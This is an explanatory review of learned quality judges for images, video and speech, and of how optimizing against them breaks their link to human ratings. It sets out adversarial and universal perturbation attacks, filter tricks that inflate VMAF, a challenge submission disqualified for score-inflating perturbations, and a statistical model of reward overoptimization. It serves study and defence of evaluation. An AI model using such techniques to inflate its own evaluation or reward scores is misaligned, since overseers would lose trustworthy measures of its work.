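# What happens to evaluation when learned judges are also optimization targets

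## What is a learned judge, and when is its score informative?

A learned judge is a model that takes an image, a recording, a video or a text and returns a number predicting how good people would find it. Researchers in image and speech processing usually call such a model a quality metric. Some judges are neural networks fitted directly to human ratings. Others measure distances between features that a network learned for a different task. The number replaces a panel of viewers or listeners, because panels are slow and expensive. Developers use it to report how good their systems are and, increasingly, to train them.

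Training a model to score well on a metric can make that metric less useful for evaluating the model. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a telecommunications standard from 2001, compares a processed recording with the clean original and predicts how listeners would rate it on a scale from 1 to 5. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a speech-denoising model. PESQ rose from 2.91 for the version trained without PESQ to 3.73 for the version trained hardest on it, but listeners in blind comparisons preferred the version with the lowest score.

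In that case, PESQ was the target judge, the one that developers train, filter or select a system to satisfy. Quality means what suitable human raters would say under a stated test procedure. A judge is informative when differences in its score still predict human preferences among the systems being compared. The same judge can therefore be informative about ten old noise removers but useless for choosing between the two best new ones.

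### From ratings to a network

Building a judge normally starts with a listening or viewing test. *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual speech test: people rate each sample from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is the sample's mean opinion score, or MOS. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) list several variants from International Telecommunication Union standards, including five-point scales for absolute quality and for degradation, and a seven-point scale for comparing two clips. Under another standard, listeners rate the speech, the background and the overall impression separately.

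DNSMOS (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2020), which Microsoft researchers built to judge noise removal methods, shows the rest of the process. The researchers ran 600 noisy clips through more than 200 of these methods and had crowdworkers rate the results, producing about 120,000 clips with a MOS. They turned each clip into a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's energy by time and frequency) and fed it to a small convolutional network that outputs a single number. To train the network, they adjusted its weights to reduce the squared difference between that number and the clip's MOS.

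The ratings were noisy. Scores for the same clips from two separate rating runs correlated at only about 0.5, though averages over groups of clips, such as all those from one method, correlated above 0.9. Most ratings fell between 3 and 4 because few methods at the time earned more. The network therefore had little excellent speech to learn from, which becomes a problem as systems improve.

### Four kinds of judge

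A full-reference metric compares an output with an original. The best-known learned example for images is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It runs the original $x$ and the distorted version $x_0$ through a network previously trained to classify images, and compares the network's internal activations instead of the pixels:

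$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot(\hat{y}^l_{hw}-\hat{y}^l_{0hw})\right\|_2^2$$

Here $l$ is a layer, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of its grid of activations. At each grid position $(h,w)$ the layer produces a list of numbers, one per channel, which LPIPS scales to unit length; $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ is the list for the original and $\hat{y}^l_{0hw}$ the list for the distorted version. LPIPS subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each channel by a weight from $w_l$, then squares and sums the results. It averages these sums over positions and adds up the layers. A small distance means the two images should look alike.

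The weights are fitted to human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed crowdworkers an original patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected 484,000 judgements, some of them for testing. In the standard version, they froze the classification network and fitted only the channel weights (1,472 for VGG, one of the networks they tried), so that the distances from the original to the two versions predicted the human choice. Retraining the whole network on the judgements improved agreement with people on the kinds of distortion used in training, but lowered it on the outputs of real image-processing algorithms.

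No-reference metrics, such as DNSMOS, score the output alone. The image metrics described in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) include KonCept512, a network fitted to a crowdsourced collection of 10,073 rated images, and NIMA, which predicts the distribution of ratings instead of just the mean. No-reference metrics have the widest use because a newly generated picture has no original to compare it with.

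Distribution-level metrics score a whole set of outputs. The usual one is the Fréchet distance between the feature statistics of real and generated images, called FID when the features come from the Inception network.

The remaining kind consists of preference models and language models used as judges. SpeechJudge, for instance, takes two clips and their transcript and predicts which clip people would find more natural. A general audio language model can do the same from a prompt and may also explain its verdict, but it needs to be checked first. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) found that the audio model Qwen2-Audio, without any tuning, chose between two clips based entirely on their order.

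### Checking a judge against people

The most common check is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank $n$ systems by the judge's scores and again by human ratings, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of system $i$. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which gives 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. On the noise removers from a 2020 competition, Reddy and colleagues measured 0.94 for DNSMOS and 0.82 for PESQ. These figures compare averages per system. A judge can do well on averages and still be poor at single clips, where even two groups of human raters agree only loosely.

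Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the item with the higher score is also the one people prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. The highest achievable score is harder to determine because people disagree. Zhang and colleagues scored a metric on each pair by the share of raters who agreed with it. By this measure, an average person scored 73.9%, the uncalibrated network features scored 67.0% to 68.9%, and older hand-built formulas scored about 63% to 64%. A judge can exceed the human figure. If four in five people prefer one patch, a randomly chosen person has an expected score of $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, while a judge that always matches the majority scores 0.8.

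An invented example shows both measures and how tuning affects them. Five systems have the scores below. The developers of system D then tune it to the judge, while the other four systems stay the same.

| System | People, before | Judge, before | People, after | Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| C | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| D | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
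| E | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Before tuning, the judge's only mistake is to swap B and C. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1-12/120 = 0.9$, and the judge orders nine of the ten pairs correctly. After tuning, D moves from fourth to first on the judge's list, while people still put it fourth. The squared differences add up to 14, $\rho$ drops to 0.3, and pairwise accuracy to 0.6.

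The judge has not changed, and it still orders A, B, C and E as well as before. All the new errors are in pairs that include D, where accuracy fell from four out of four to one out of four. These are the pairs that D's developers care about. The old correlation of 0.9 is correct, but it doesn't support D's new score of 4.4 because it was measured on a different set of systems.

### Why an old correlation may not carry over

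A correlation can also fall without any tuning, because it depends on which systems are tested. If the systems range from robotic to nearly natural, most pairs are easy and almost any sensible judge ranks them correctly. Without the bad systems, only the hard pairs remain.

Asonitis and colleagues tested the same judges of synthetic speech on six collections of human ratings. On BVCC, a collection of older synthetic speech full of audible defects, the judges UTMOS and SCOREQ had pairwise accuracies of 0.892 and 0.909. On clean speech from four commercial systems, their accuracies were 0.510 and 0.502, slightly worse than always picking the longer clip, which scored 0.524. The judges could still detect damage. When the researchers added noise to clean clips or cut their high frequencies, the judges scored the original above the damaged copy 77% to 99.8% of the time.

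Much of that collapse comes from disagreement among the raters. Each commercial pair had fifteen raters, and when the researchers split them into random halves, the two majorities agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 81% for the older speech. Overall, the four systems split the votes almost evenly. Asonitis and colleagues also report a human ceiling of 0.764 for this collection, which is the share of listeners who side with the majority. But they measured it only on pairs with a clear majority, and some clear majorities arise by luck, so the real room for improvement is probably smaller than the gap between 0.51 and 0.764 suggests. A judge that scores at chance on this collection may be missing a weak preference, or the listeners may have almost no preference to detect.

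Other comparisons of synthetic speech gave mixed results. In *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (2025), UTMOS correlated well with MOS on a collection of older systems and notably worse on a more recent one. *TTSDS2* (2025) covered 20 systems and four kinds of speech. Only one of the MOS-predicting networks did well on all four kinds, with an average rank correlation of 0.57, though several others worked on audiobook recordings.

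For noise removal, the problem seems to lie more with particular judges. *DNSMOS P.835* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2021) presented a later version of DNSMOS whose overall quality score correlated at 0.98 with human ratings. Jepsen and Jensen had 92 volunteers compare the outputs of four current noise removers with each other and with clean speech. Differences in the same DNSMOS score had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the direction of listeners' preference. The two correlations are not directly comparable because the second is for single utterances, where ratings are noisy. But the same noise affected every judge in the test, and another judge, SCOREQ, still reached 0.75.

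New systems can also make new kinds of mistake. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained networks to remove noise, remove blur, enlarge images and compress them, using each of eleven metrics as the training objective, and asked 25 people to compare the results. On LIVE, an older database of artificially degraded photographs, the hand-built metric FSIM had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.965, compared with 0.932 for LPIPS. On the newly trained networks, FSIM's correlation fell to between 0.05 and 0.24, depending on the task, while LPIPS's was between 0.71 and 0.86, so a developer who relied on LIVE to choose between them would have picked the less accurate metric for these networks.

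The exact size of the drop means little, since eleven networks per task is a small number for a rank correlation and LIVE compares single images rather than systems. The reversal is harder to dismiss. Part of it comes from the effect shown in the worked example, as a metric gave the best score to the network trained on it in 43 of 44 cases. Unfamiliar distortions may account for another part, because Ding and colleagues note that some distortions their trained networks produced do not occur in the traditional databases.

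### What people do with the score

How far a judge's past record applies depends on how developers use its score. The mildest use is reporting, where a team scores a finished system once and publishes the number. The next is selection, where a team keeps the highest-scoring of many model versions saved during training (checkpoints), or generates many candidate outputs and shows the user the top one. Filtering applies selection to training data by dropping samples that score below a threshold. Finally, the score can serve as a loss, which training minimizes, or as a reward, which reinforcement learning maximizes.

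These uses differ in optimization pressure, which is how hard they push a system toward a high score. Keeping the best of ten thousand candidates gives the judge's errors far more chances to affect the result than keeping the best of four checkpoints. Using the judge as a loss usually applies even more pressure, because its gradient shows how to change every pixel or audio sample to raise the score, whether or not the change improves the output.

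Asonitis and colleagues note that speech developers use learned judges to rank systems, to decide whether a release is ready and, more recently, as rewards. Antsiferova and colleagues point to video encoders with a setting that maximises the learned metric VMAF, and to a search engine that used estimated image quality to rank its results. Developers often use one judge for several of these purposes at once. A team that never trained on a metric may still have used it to choose the checkpoint, in which case the published score is partly a result of that selection.

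This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is fine as a warning but too vague to predict when a judge will fail. It doesn't specify how much optimization pressure it takes, which measures fail first, or whether quality stalls or falls. It also covers several mechanisms. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises a taxonomy of four, ranging from an ordinary gap between measure and goal to deliberate gaming.

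Goodhart's law, read literally, is sometimes wrong. When Ding and colleagues trained networks to optimize LPIPS, people ranked those networks first or second of eleven in three of the four tasks. Networks trained on some other metrics looked worse to people than networks trained on plain pixel error.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) replaces the slogan with four possible outcomes as the score climbs without limit. In one, the score stays informative and quality reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the score loses its correlation with quality among the top scorers, but quality keeps rising. In the weak case, quality stops short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme quality, and on how the two vary together. Strathern's sentence fits the benign and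 strong cases about equally well, although a developer could keep training in the benign case and would need to stop in the strong one.

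## How can a score be raised without improving the image, video or sound?

A judge's score can diverge from people's opinions without any training. An attacker can start with a finished image or recording and search for the slight change that raises the score most. Researchers call this an adversarial attack, and the change it produces an adversarial perturbation. The method comes from work on image classifiers, where a change too small to see can make a network mistake one object for another.

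### The search for a perturbation

Write $J(x)$ for the judge's score on an input $x$, and $d$ for a list of changes, one for each pixel value or audio sample. The attack is then the problem

$$\max_d \; J(x+d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|\le\varepsilon$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the changed input close to the original. In the most common version, the size of $d$ is its largest entry in absolute value, so no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$.

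An attacker who can run the judge's network can also compute its gradient $g$, which lists how fast the score rises as each pixel value increases. For small changes,

$$J(x+d)\approx J(x)+\sum_i g_i d_i$$

The sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient, $d_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which raises the score by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

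The attack works because it changes many pixel values at once, each in the direction that raises the score. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If all the gradient entries had the same size, the attack would raise the score by 268,203 times the effect of changing one value. Random noise of the same strength raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its typical net effect is only about 518 times the effect of changing one value (518 is roughly the square root of 268,203). Real networks aren't linear and their gradients are uneven, so these figures are only an illustration.

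A stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x_t))\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The same kind of search works on metrics that score whole sets of images, including FID.

Attacking a quality judge raises a problem that attacks on classifiers don't have. A photograph of a dog with some visible noise is still a photograph of a dog, but visible noise does lower its quality. An attack therefore shows a flaw only if people see no change, or see a change for the worse while the score goes up. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, dealt with this by asking people. They replaced the fixed bound with a penalty and maximized

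$$-D(x+d,\,x)+\lambda\,\big(J(x+d)-q\big)^2$$

where $D$ is a full-reference metric that estimates how different the two images look, $q$ is the human rating of the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much visible change the attack may spend on moving the score. They ran this on 12 images with four no-reference judges and four choices of $D$, using 32 values of $\lambda$ each time. Fifteen viewers then said whether each result looked the same as its original. For every combination, the researchers kept the image that moved the score furthest while viewers still missed the difference 75% of the time.

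All four judges were vulnerable. One of them, BRISQUE, relies on hand-designed image statistics, so the weakness isn't limited to deep networks. A perturbation computed for one judge generally didn't work on the others. When Zhang, Li and colleagues dropped the penalty and maximized only the score, every judge gave higher scores to pictures with obvious distortions.

### Two hundred steps on a speech score

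The Real-TSE Challenge, a 2026 competition, asked teams to extract one person's voice from recordings of real conversations, given a sample of that voice. The organisers planned to rank systems on four automatic measures. Token error rate is the share of words or characters that a speech recogniser gets wrong in the output. An F1 score measures whether the system outputs speech when, and only when, the target speaker is talking. Speaker similarity compares the output with the voice sample. The organisers chose OVRL, the overall score from the later version of DNSMOS, to measure sound quality.

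Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, describe the system from Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory that won the offline track. While competing, the team noticed several entries on the leaderboard with DNSMOS scores above 3.5. Clean recordings from VCTK, a standard speech collection, score only about 3.2, and a voice pulled out of a noisy conversation is unlikely to sound better than that. The team therefore tested how far the score would go if they attacked it directly. Their procedure starts from the finished output of their own system and treats each recording separately:

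1. Set the change to zero at every audio sample.
2. Pass each value of the change through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and multiply by 0.01. The waveform itself runs from −1 to 1, so no sample can move by more than 0.01.
3. Add the change to the recording and compute a loss with three parts: the difference between the new and old spectrograms, the squared distance of DNSMOS from 5, and the distance of speaker similarity from 1.
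4. Follow the gradient back through the judges to the change, and update the change to reduce the loss.
5. Repeat for 200 steps.

Klement and colleagues report that this worked without special tuning of the step size, the number of steps or the weights in the loss. They ran it against different combinations of judges. P.808 in the table is the original DNSMOS network from 2020, which they never attacked.

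| Judges attacked | Token error rate | F1 | Speaker similarity | DNSMOS OVRL | DNSMOS P.808 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 2.83 | 3.33 |
| OVRL | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 4.18 | 3.33 |
| English speaker model | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 2.80 | 3.33 |
| English speaker model, OVRL | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 4.11 | 3.33 |
| Both speaker models, OVRL | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 4.07 | 3.33 |

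OVRL rose by 1.35 points, to almost a full point above the score for clean speech, while P.808 stayed the same to two decimal places. Speaker similarity behaved similarly. The challenge used separate models for English and Chinese. When the team attacked only the English model, similarity under the Chinese model stayed at around 0.5. Attacking all three judges together was nearly as effective, with OVRL still reaching 4.07.

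The team calls the perturbation barely perceptible, based on their own listening rather than a panel's. The unchanged error rate and P.808 score make unnoticed damage less likely but don't rule it out, because a speech recognizer can tolerate some noise and the P.808 score comes from a learned judge that has its own flaws.

Klement and colleagues had also used these judges in the ordinary way, as part of the training loss. DNSMOS had a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for speaker similarity and 10 for the main reconstruction loss. To measure the effect, they trained the system again without either judge in the loss. Token error rate was 0.37 both times. OVRL was 2.84 with the judges and 2.89 without them, so training on DNSMOS hadn't raised the DNSMOS score. Only speaker similarity changed much, at 0.55 with the judges and 0.47 without, but the team heard no significant difference in the speaker's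 identity in the few examples they compared. When they optimized more strongly for similarity, the system began to produce sounds resembling the target speaker in passages where nobody was talking. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training on DNSMOS, because the team had also used it to remove training clips that scored below 3.0.

*SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge*, the organisers' account (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), reports that some other teams' submissions had unusually high OVRL scores without a matching gain in P.808 or in how they sounded. The organisers collected human ratings for the top five systems in each track. On the offline track, OVRL's correlation with those ratings was below 0.2, compared with a little under 0.5 for P.808, so they replaced OVRL with P.808 in the official ranking. They also disqualified one submission for adding adversarial perturbations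 to its waveforms.

The valid entries' high scores are more interesting than the disqualified entry's because those teams broke no rule. Wang and colleagues mention several practices that could have contributed, including training with losses related to DNSMOS, choosing between alternative outputs by their automatic scores, and running the official scoring scripts repeatedly during development. They don't separate the effects of these practices, so nobody can tell from the challenge how much each one matters.

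### One pattern for every image

Computing a new perturbation for every input is slow. An attacker can instead look for a single pattern that raises the score of almost any image:

$$\max_d \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} J(x_k+d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|\le\varepsilon$$

The sum runs over $N$ training images $x_k$. Once the attacker has found this universal perturbation, applying it requires one addition per image and no further access to the judge.

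Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, trained patterns that raise an image's score when added to it, for seven metrics. They trained each 256-by-256-pixel pattern on 10,000 photographs and tiled it across every frame of high-resolution videos. On one metric, PaQ-2-PiQ, they compared the pattern with an attack that takes 1,000 gradient steps on each image. On average, the pattern achieved about 70% of the slower attack's gain in 0.1% of the time, but that average includes very strong patterns. At the weakest setting, the pattern raised the score by 4.2 points, while the slower attack raised it by 28.2.

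The strong patterns leave a visible texture over the picture. Shumitskaya and colleagues made the texture almost invisible by applying it more strongly in high-contrast areas, where people notice distortion less, and the score still rose. They judged the visibility by eye, without a panel of viewers.

To compare the seven metrics, the researchers added the patterns to 20 videos, compressed the videos and calculated how much each metric rose for a given loss in PSNR, a simple measure of pixel error. SPAQ, NIMA and KonCept512 were resistant, while PaQ-2-PiQ, Linearity, VSFA and MDTVSFA were vulnerable. MDTVSFA also had the highest correlation with human ratings of the seven, at 0.94 on one standard benchmark, so a developer choosing by correlation would have picked one of the metrics that were easiest to manipulate.

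The larger benchmark from Antsiferova and colleagues tested 15 no-reference metrics under nine attacks, three that used universal patterns and six that computed a perturbation for each image. All 15 metrics were susceptible. MANIQA, META-IQA, NIMA, RANK-IQA and MDTVSFA were the most resistant overall, and FPR was the least. Attacks raised FPR's score by an average of 2.59, on a scale where unattacked images score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for MANIQA.

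All seven metrics from the earlier study were also in this benchmark, and the results hardly agree:

| Metric | Stability score, 2022 study (higher is better) | Average gain, 15-metric benchmark (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SPAQ | 2.6 | 0.67 |
| NIMA | −0.1 | 0.17 |
| KonCept512 | −0.3 | 0.33 |
| VSFA | −3.8 | 0.90 |
| Linearity | −4.2 | 0.68 |
| MDTVSFA | −4.8 | 0.28 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | −5.3 | 0.52 |

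The two studies' robustness rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.07. Seven metrics are too few for a precise figure, but SPAQ went from best to fifth and MDTVSFA from sixth to second. The studies used different attacks, and Shumitskaya and colleagues measured scores after compression, which can remove part of a fine pattern. Even within the larger benchmark, the ranking depends on the attack, so it makes little sense to call a metric robust without saying which one was used. MANIQA's score fell when the team added an optimized universal pattern but rose sharply under repeated gradient steps, where CLIP-IQA was the most robust.

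Antsiferova and colleagues found that most of the more robust metrics crop or resize the image before scoring it. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which probably weakens a fine perturbation. Their benchmark had no human viewers either. It estimated visible damage with PSNR and two other simple formulas, so it measures how far scores move but not exactly what people would have seen.

### Contrast and sharpening

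Some scores rise after edits that anyone can make in a photo editor. VMAF, which Netflix developed with the University of Southern California, compares a processed video with the original. It combines several hand-designed measurements using a model fitted to viewers' ratings. Companies often use it to compare video encoders (the programs that compress video), so an encoder that adjusts the picture before compressing it can score higher than its competitors without compressing video any better.

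Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021), in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, looked for such adjustments on 618 videos using standard contrast, brightness and sharpening filters. They needed no gradients, because they chose the filter settings with a genetic algorithm, which kept the settings with the highest VMAF and varied them further. The most effective filter was CLAHE, which increases contrast separately in each region of the picture. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and at most by 218.8%, relative to the score of the original video compared with itself. That score is about 100, so the altered copies scored well above a perfect copy. The gains stayed about the same when the researchers compressed the videos afterwards.

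The team then showed six videos to 114 people, who compared the originals with five filtered versions. VMAF was 46% higher on average for the filtered versions, but viewers preferred the original in 58.3% of direct comparisons. In most cases where CLAHE had raised VMAF by more than 50 points, the picture looked worse. Viewers ranked only one filter above the originals, a tone-mapping method that redistributes brightness. Some of VMAF's gain may therefore reflect a picture that people like better, even though it is less faithful to the source.

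Netflix had already responded to earlier reports of this problem with a version called VMAF NEG, short for "no enhancement gain", which it recommends for comparing encoders. Siniukov and colleagues also raised NEG scores, by 5.93% on average and 23.6% at most, by adjusting brightness and sharpening the picture. NEG clearly reduced the problem, but a gain of a few percent can be enough to change which of two good encoders ranks higher.

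A small neural network can replace the hand-made filters. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained a network with 32,707 weights to alter images before JPEG compression. They trained a separate version for each of four full-reference metrics, then asked 531 people to choose between images that were simply compressed and images that the network had altered first.

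| Target metric | Metric scored the altered image higher | People preferred the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |

People mostly preferred the image with the lower score, whereas they would have split about evenly if the metric had merely stopped being informative. VIF and HaarPSI are hand-built formulas, and VIF had the worst result of the four, so learning isn't what makes a metric vulnerable. Scores from the older formulas PSNR and SSIM didn't rise with the target metric. The researchers suggest using these formulas to detect this kind of manipulation, but say they match people's judgments too poorly to measure quality themselves.

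A larger experiment of the same kind, with 1,027 participants, covered ten metrics, including these four. The networks again raised the scores of JPEG images significantly, while viewers found the quality unchanged or lower.

### High scores for badly damaged outputs

Most of these attacks are designed to keep the damage small. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) did the opposite, testing how much they could damage a recording without changing its score. They started from 30 clean recordings and pushed each as far from the original as possible while keeping its score on the speech judge UTMOS steady. They did this on the raw waveform and also inside HiFi-GAN and EnCodec, two networks that many speech synthesis systems use to produce sound.

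All three versions produced badly degraded speech with a high score. On the raw waveform, the first step covered the voice in white noise and the score dropped sharply. Over the remaining steps, the optimizer adjusted the noise until the UTMOS score rose again. Huang and Toda checked these results with PESQ and by listening themselves. They ran their listening test only on the opposite attack, which is meant to lower the score while keeping the speech intact. That attack failed, because even its best version, which cut UTMOS from 4.30 to 1.36, also lowered the ratings of 14 listeners from 4.46 to 3.11.

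Under these attacks, UTMOS failed to detect severe damage, but the researchers found no way to make it give low scores to speech that still sounded good. A developer comparing finished systems may never encounter the strange noises that UTMOS overrates, but optimizing a system for a high score can push it toward producing them. Huang and Toda therefore warn against using UTMOS as a training target, but they don't reject it for passive evaluation.

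*On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG* (Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues, 2026) showed the same thing happening in ordinary training. An image codec has an encoder that compresses a picture and a decoder that reconstructs it. The researchers trained either the encoder or the decoder of three neural network codecs a little further, with NEG as the only measure of distortion.

For one codec, training the decoder raised NEG from 79.78 to 85.10 but lowered PSNR from 31.55 to 13.86 decibels, a nearly sixtyfold increase in squared pixel error. Horizontal lines covered the pictures, and the other two decoders produced checkerboard patterns. Training the encoder did much less harm. In the first codec, it raised NEG to 82.83 and lowered PSNR to 29.22 decibels, perhaps because the unchanged decoder could still produce only the kinds of picture it had learned to produce.

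The damage was also easy to prevent. When Fingscheidt and colleagues gave NEG 80% of the weight in the loss and split the rest between two simpler fidelity measures, the same decoder reached a NEG of 81.82 with PSNR at 31.09. The mixed loss avoided the artifacts, but they compared the pictures only by eye and ran no viewer study, so their results don't show that people prefer its pictures to those of the original codec.

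*SEGA* (2025) presents an attack designed to transfer to no-reference image metrics whose internals the attacker can't see, while *FS-IQA* (2025) and *BiRQA* (2026) propose metrics designed to be more robust. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes to an image can also inflate the scores it gets from multimodal language models that judge image quality. Moscow State University's online robustness benchmark doesn't include these newer judges. It lists the same 15 metrics as the original paper, none of them newer than 2022.

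### From an attack to ordinary training

A successful attack proves that at least one input's score is too high, so a high score alone can't establish that an output is good. Attacks are a useful test that takes little effort, because one clear example is enough to prove this.

Ordinary training may not find a flaw that an attack exposes. An attacker works on one recording at a time and can change every sample, whereas training adjusts the weights of a system that must produce the right perturbation for recordings it has never encountered. The rest of the training loss also rewards accurate output. Klement and colleagues describe their attack as an upper bound on what training could achieve. In their experiments, 200 steps on the waveform added 1.35 points to OVRL, while the DNSMOS term in their training loss added nothing.

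A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that raises the score of nearly every image. A network can learn to add this pattern instead of working out a new perturbation for each image, and its last few layers could do that. The experiments on NEG fit this explanation. When Fingscheidt and colleagues trained only the final block of one decoder, which has about 10,000 weights, a single pass through the training data raised NEG by two points and lowered PSNR by eight decibels. They traced the artifacts in all three codecs mainly to the last few blocks.

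Zhang, Li and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that a no-reference metric must survive their attack before it can guide image restoration, because surviving the attack is the easier task. This requirement would be too strong if applied to all judges. LPIPS was wrong on most of the altered JPEG images, yet it worked well as a training objective for Ding and colleagues. LPIPS is a full-reference metric, so it constrains training more than a no-reference judge does.

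A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one because a different attack may still work. SPAQ had the best stability score of seven metrics in 2022, but in the next benchmark, attacks raised the quality scores it gave by two thirds of their normal range.

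## Why do score and quality separate under optimization, and how soon?

Ordinary selection by a judge's score favours the judge's mistakes, even when nobody is deliberately looking for them. If a judge overrates some outputs and underrates others at random, the output with the highest score is probably one that it overrated. A simple model shows how large this effect is, and that random error alone can't explain why quality sometimes falls.

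### Random error and the best of 100

Suppose an output has quality $Q$ and the judge gives it the score $S=Q+E$, where $E$ is the judge's error. Let $Q$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed with mean zero. To predict quality from the score, choose the number $b$ that makes $Q-bS$ uncorrelated with $S$. The covariance of $Q$ and $S$ is $\mathrm{var}(Q)$, so $b=\mathrm{var}(Q)/\mathrm{var}(S)$. For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so $Q-bS$ averages zero at every score, and

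$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(Q)}{\mathrm{var}(Q)+\mathrm{var}(E)}$$

Now let both variances be 1, so expected quality is half the score. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, and the highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates therefore has an average score of about 3.55 and an average quality of about 1.77. This is far better than a typical output, but a developer who reads the score as quality will believe the gain is twice as large as it is. With an error-free judge, the average quality would be 2.51.

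Selection also makes the judge worse at ranking what remains. In the full pool, score and quality have a correlation of $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$. Keeping only the top 1% by score leaves about a tenth of the score's variance, 0.2 instead of 2. At any given score, quality still varies as much as before, with a variance of 0.5. Among the survivors, the variance of quality is $0.2/4+0.5=0.55$ and its covariance with the score is $0.2/2=0.1$, so the correlation is

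$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.2\times0.55}}\approx0.30$$

The judge picks the better of two random outputs 75% of the time in the full pool, but a little under 60% of the time among those that survive selection. A one-point difference in score still predicts a half-point difference in quality. Accuracy falls because the survivors' scores are so close together that the judge's errors matter more than the differences between scores, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

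Speech researchers have tested judges under these conditions. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) describes a competition track for predicting the ratings of only the best speech systems. The track used new listening tests that earlier work had run on roughly the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6% of 187 systems ranked by MOS. Several teams beat the baseline, but according to *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025), overall performance was significantly lower than with the original ratings. These systems were selected by human rating instead of judge score, but the model predicts the same loss, since cutting the variance of quality to a tenth also gives a correlation of 0.30.

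*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) found a similar problem with summarization metrics. On two collections, metrics lost their correlation with human judgements as the comparison narrowed to the best systems, and some correlations became negative. On another collection, several metrics improved. In the simple model, range restriction weakens a correlation but never reverses it, so the negative values must have another explanation, such as chance in a small group of systems or errors that depend on quality.

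In this model, expected quality also always rises with the score, so more selection never hurts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and pointed out that when quality falls, either the errors have a different distribution than the model assumes or something else is going wrong.

### Rare but very large errors

With normal errors, a very high score is still good evidence of quality. A score of 10 most likely comes from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because an error of 10 is so improbable. If large errors are more common, with a probability density that falls as $1/x^4$, an error of 10 on an average output is more than 10,000 times as likely as an error of 5 on an output of quality 5. The highest-scoring outputs are then mostly those with the largest errors.

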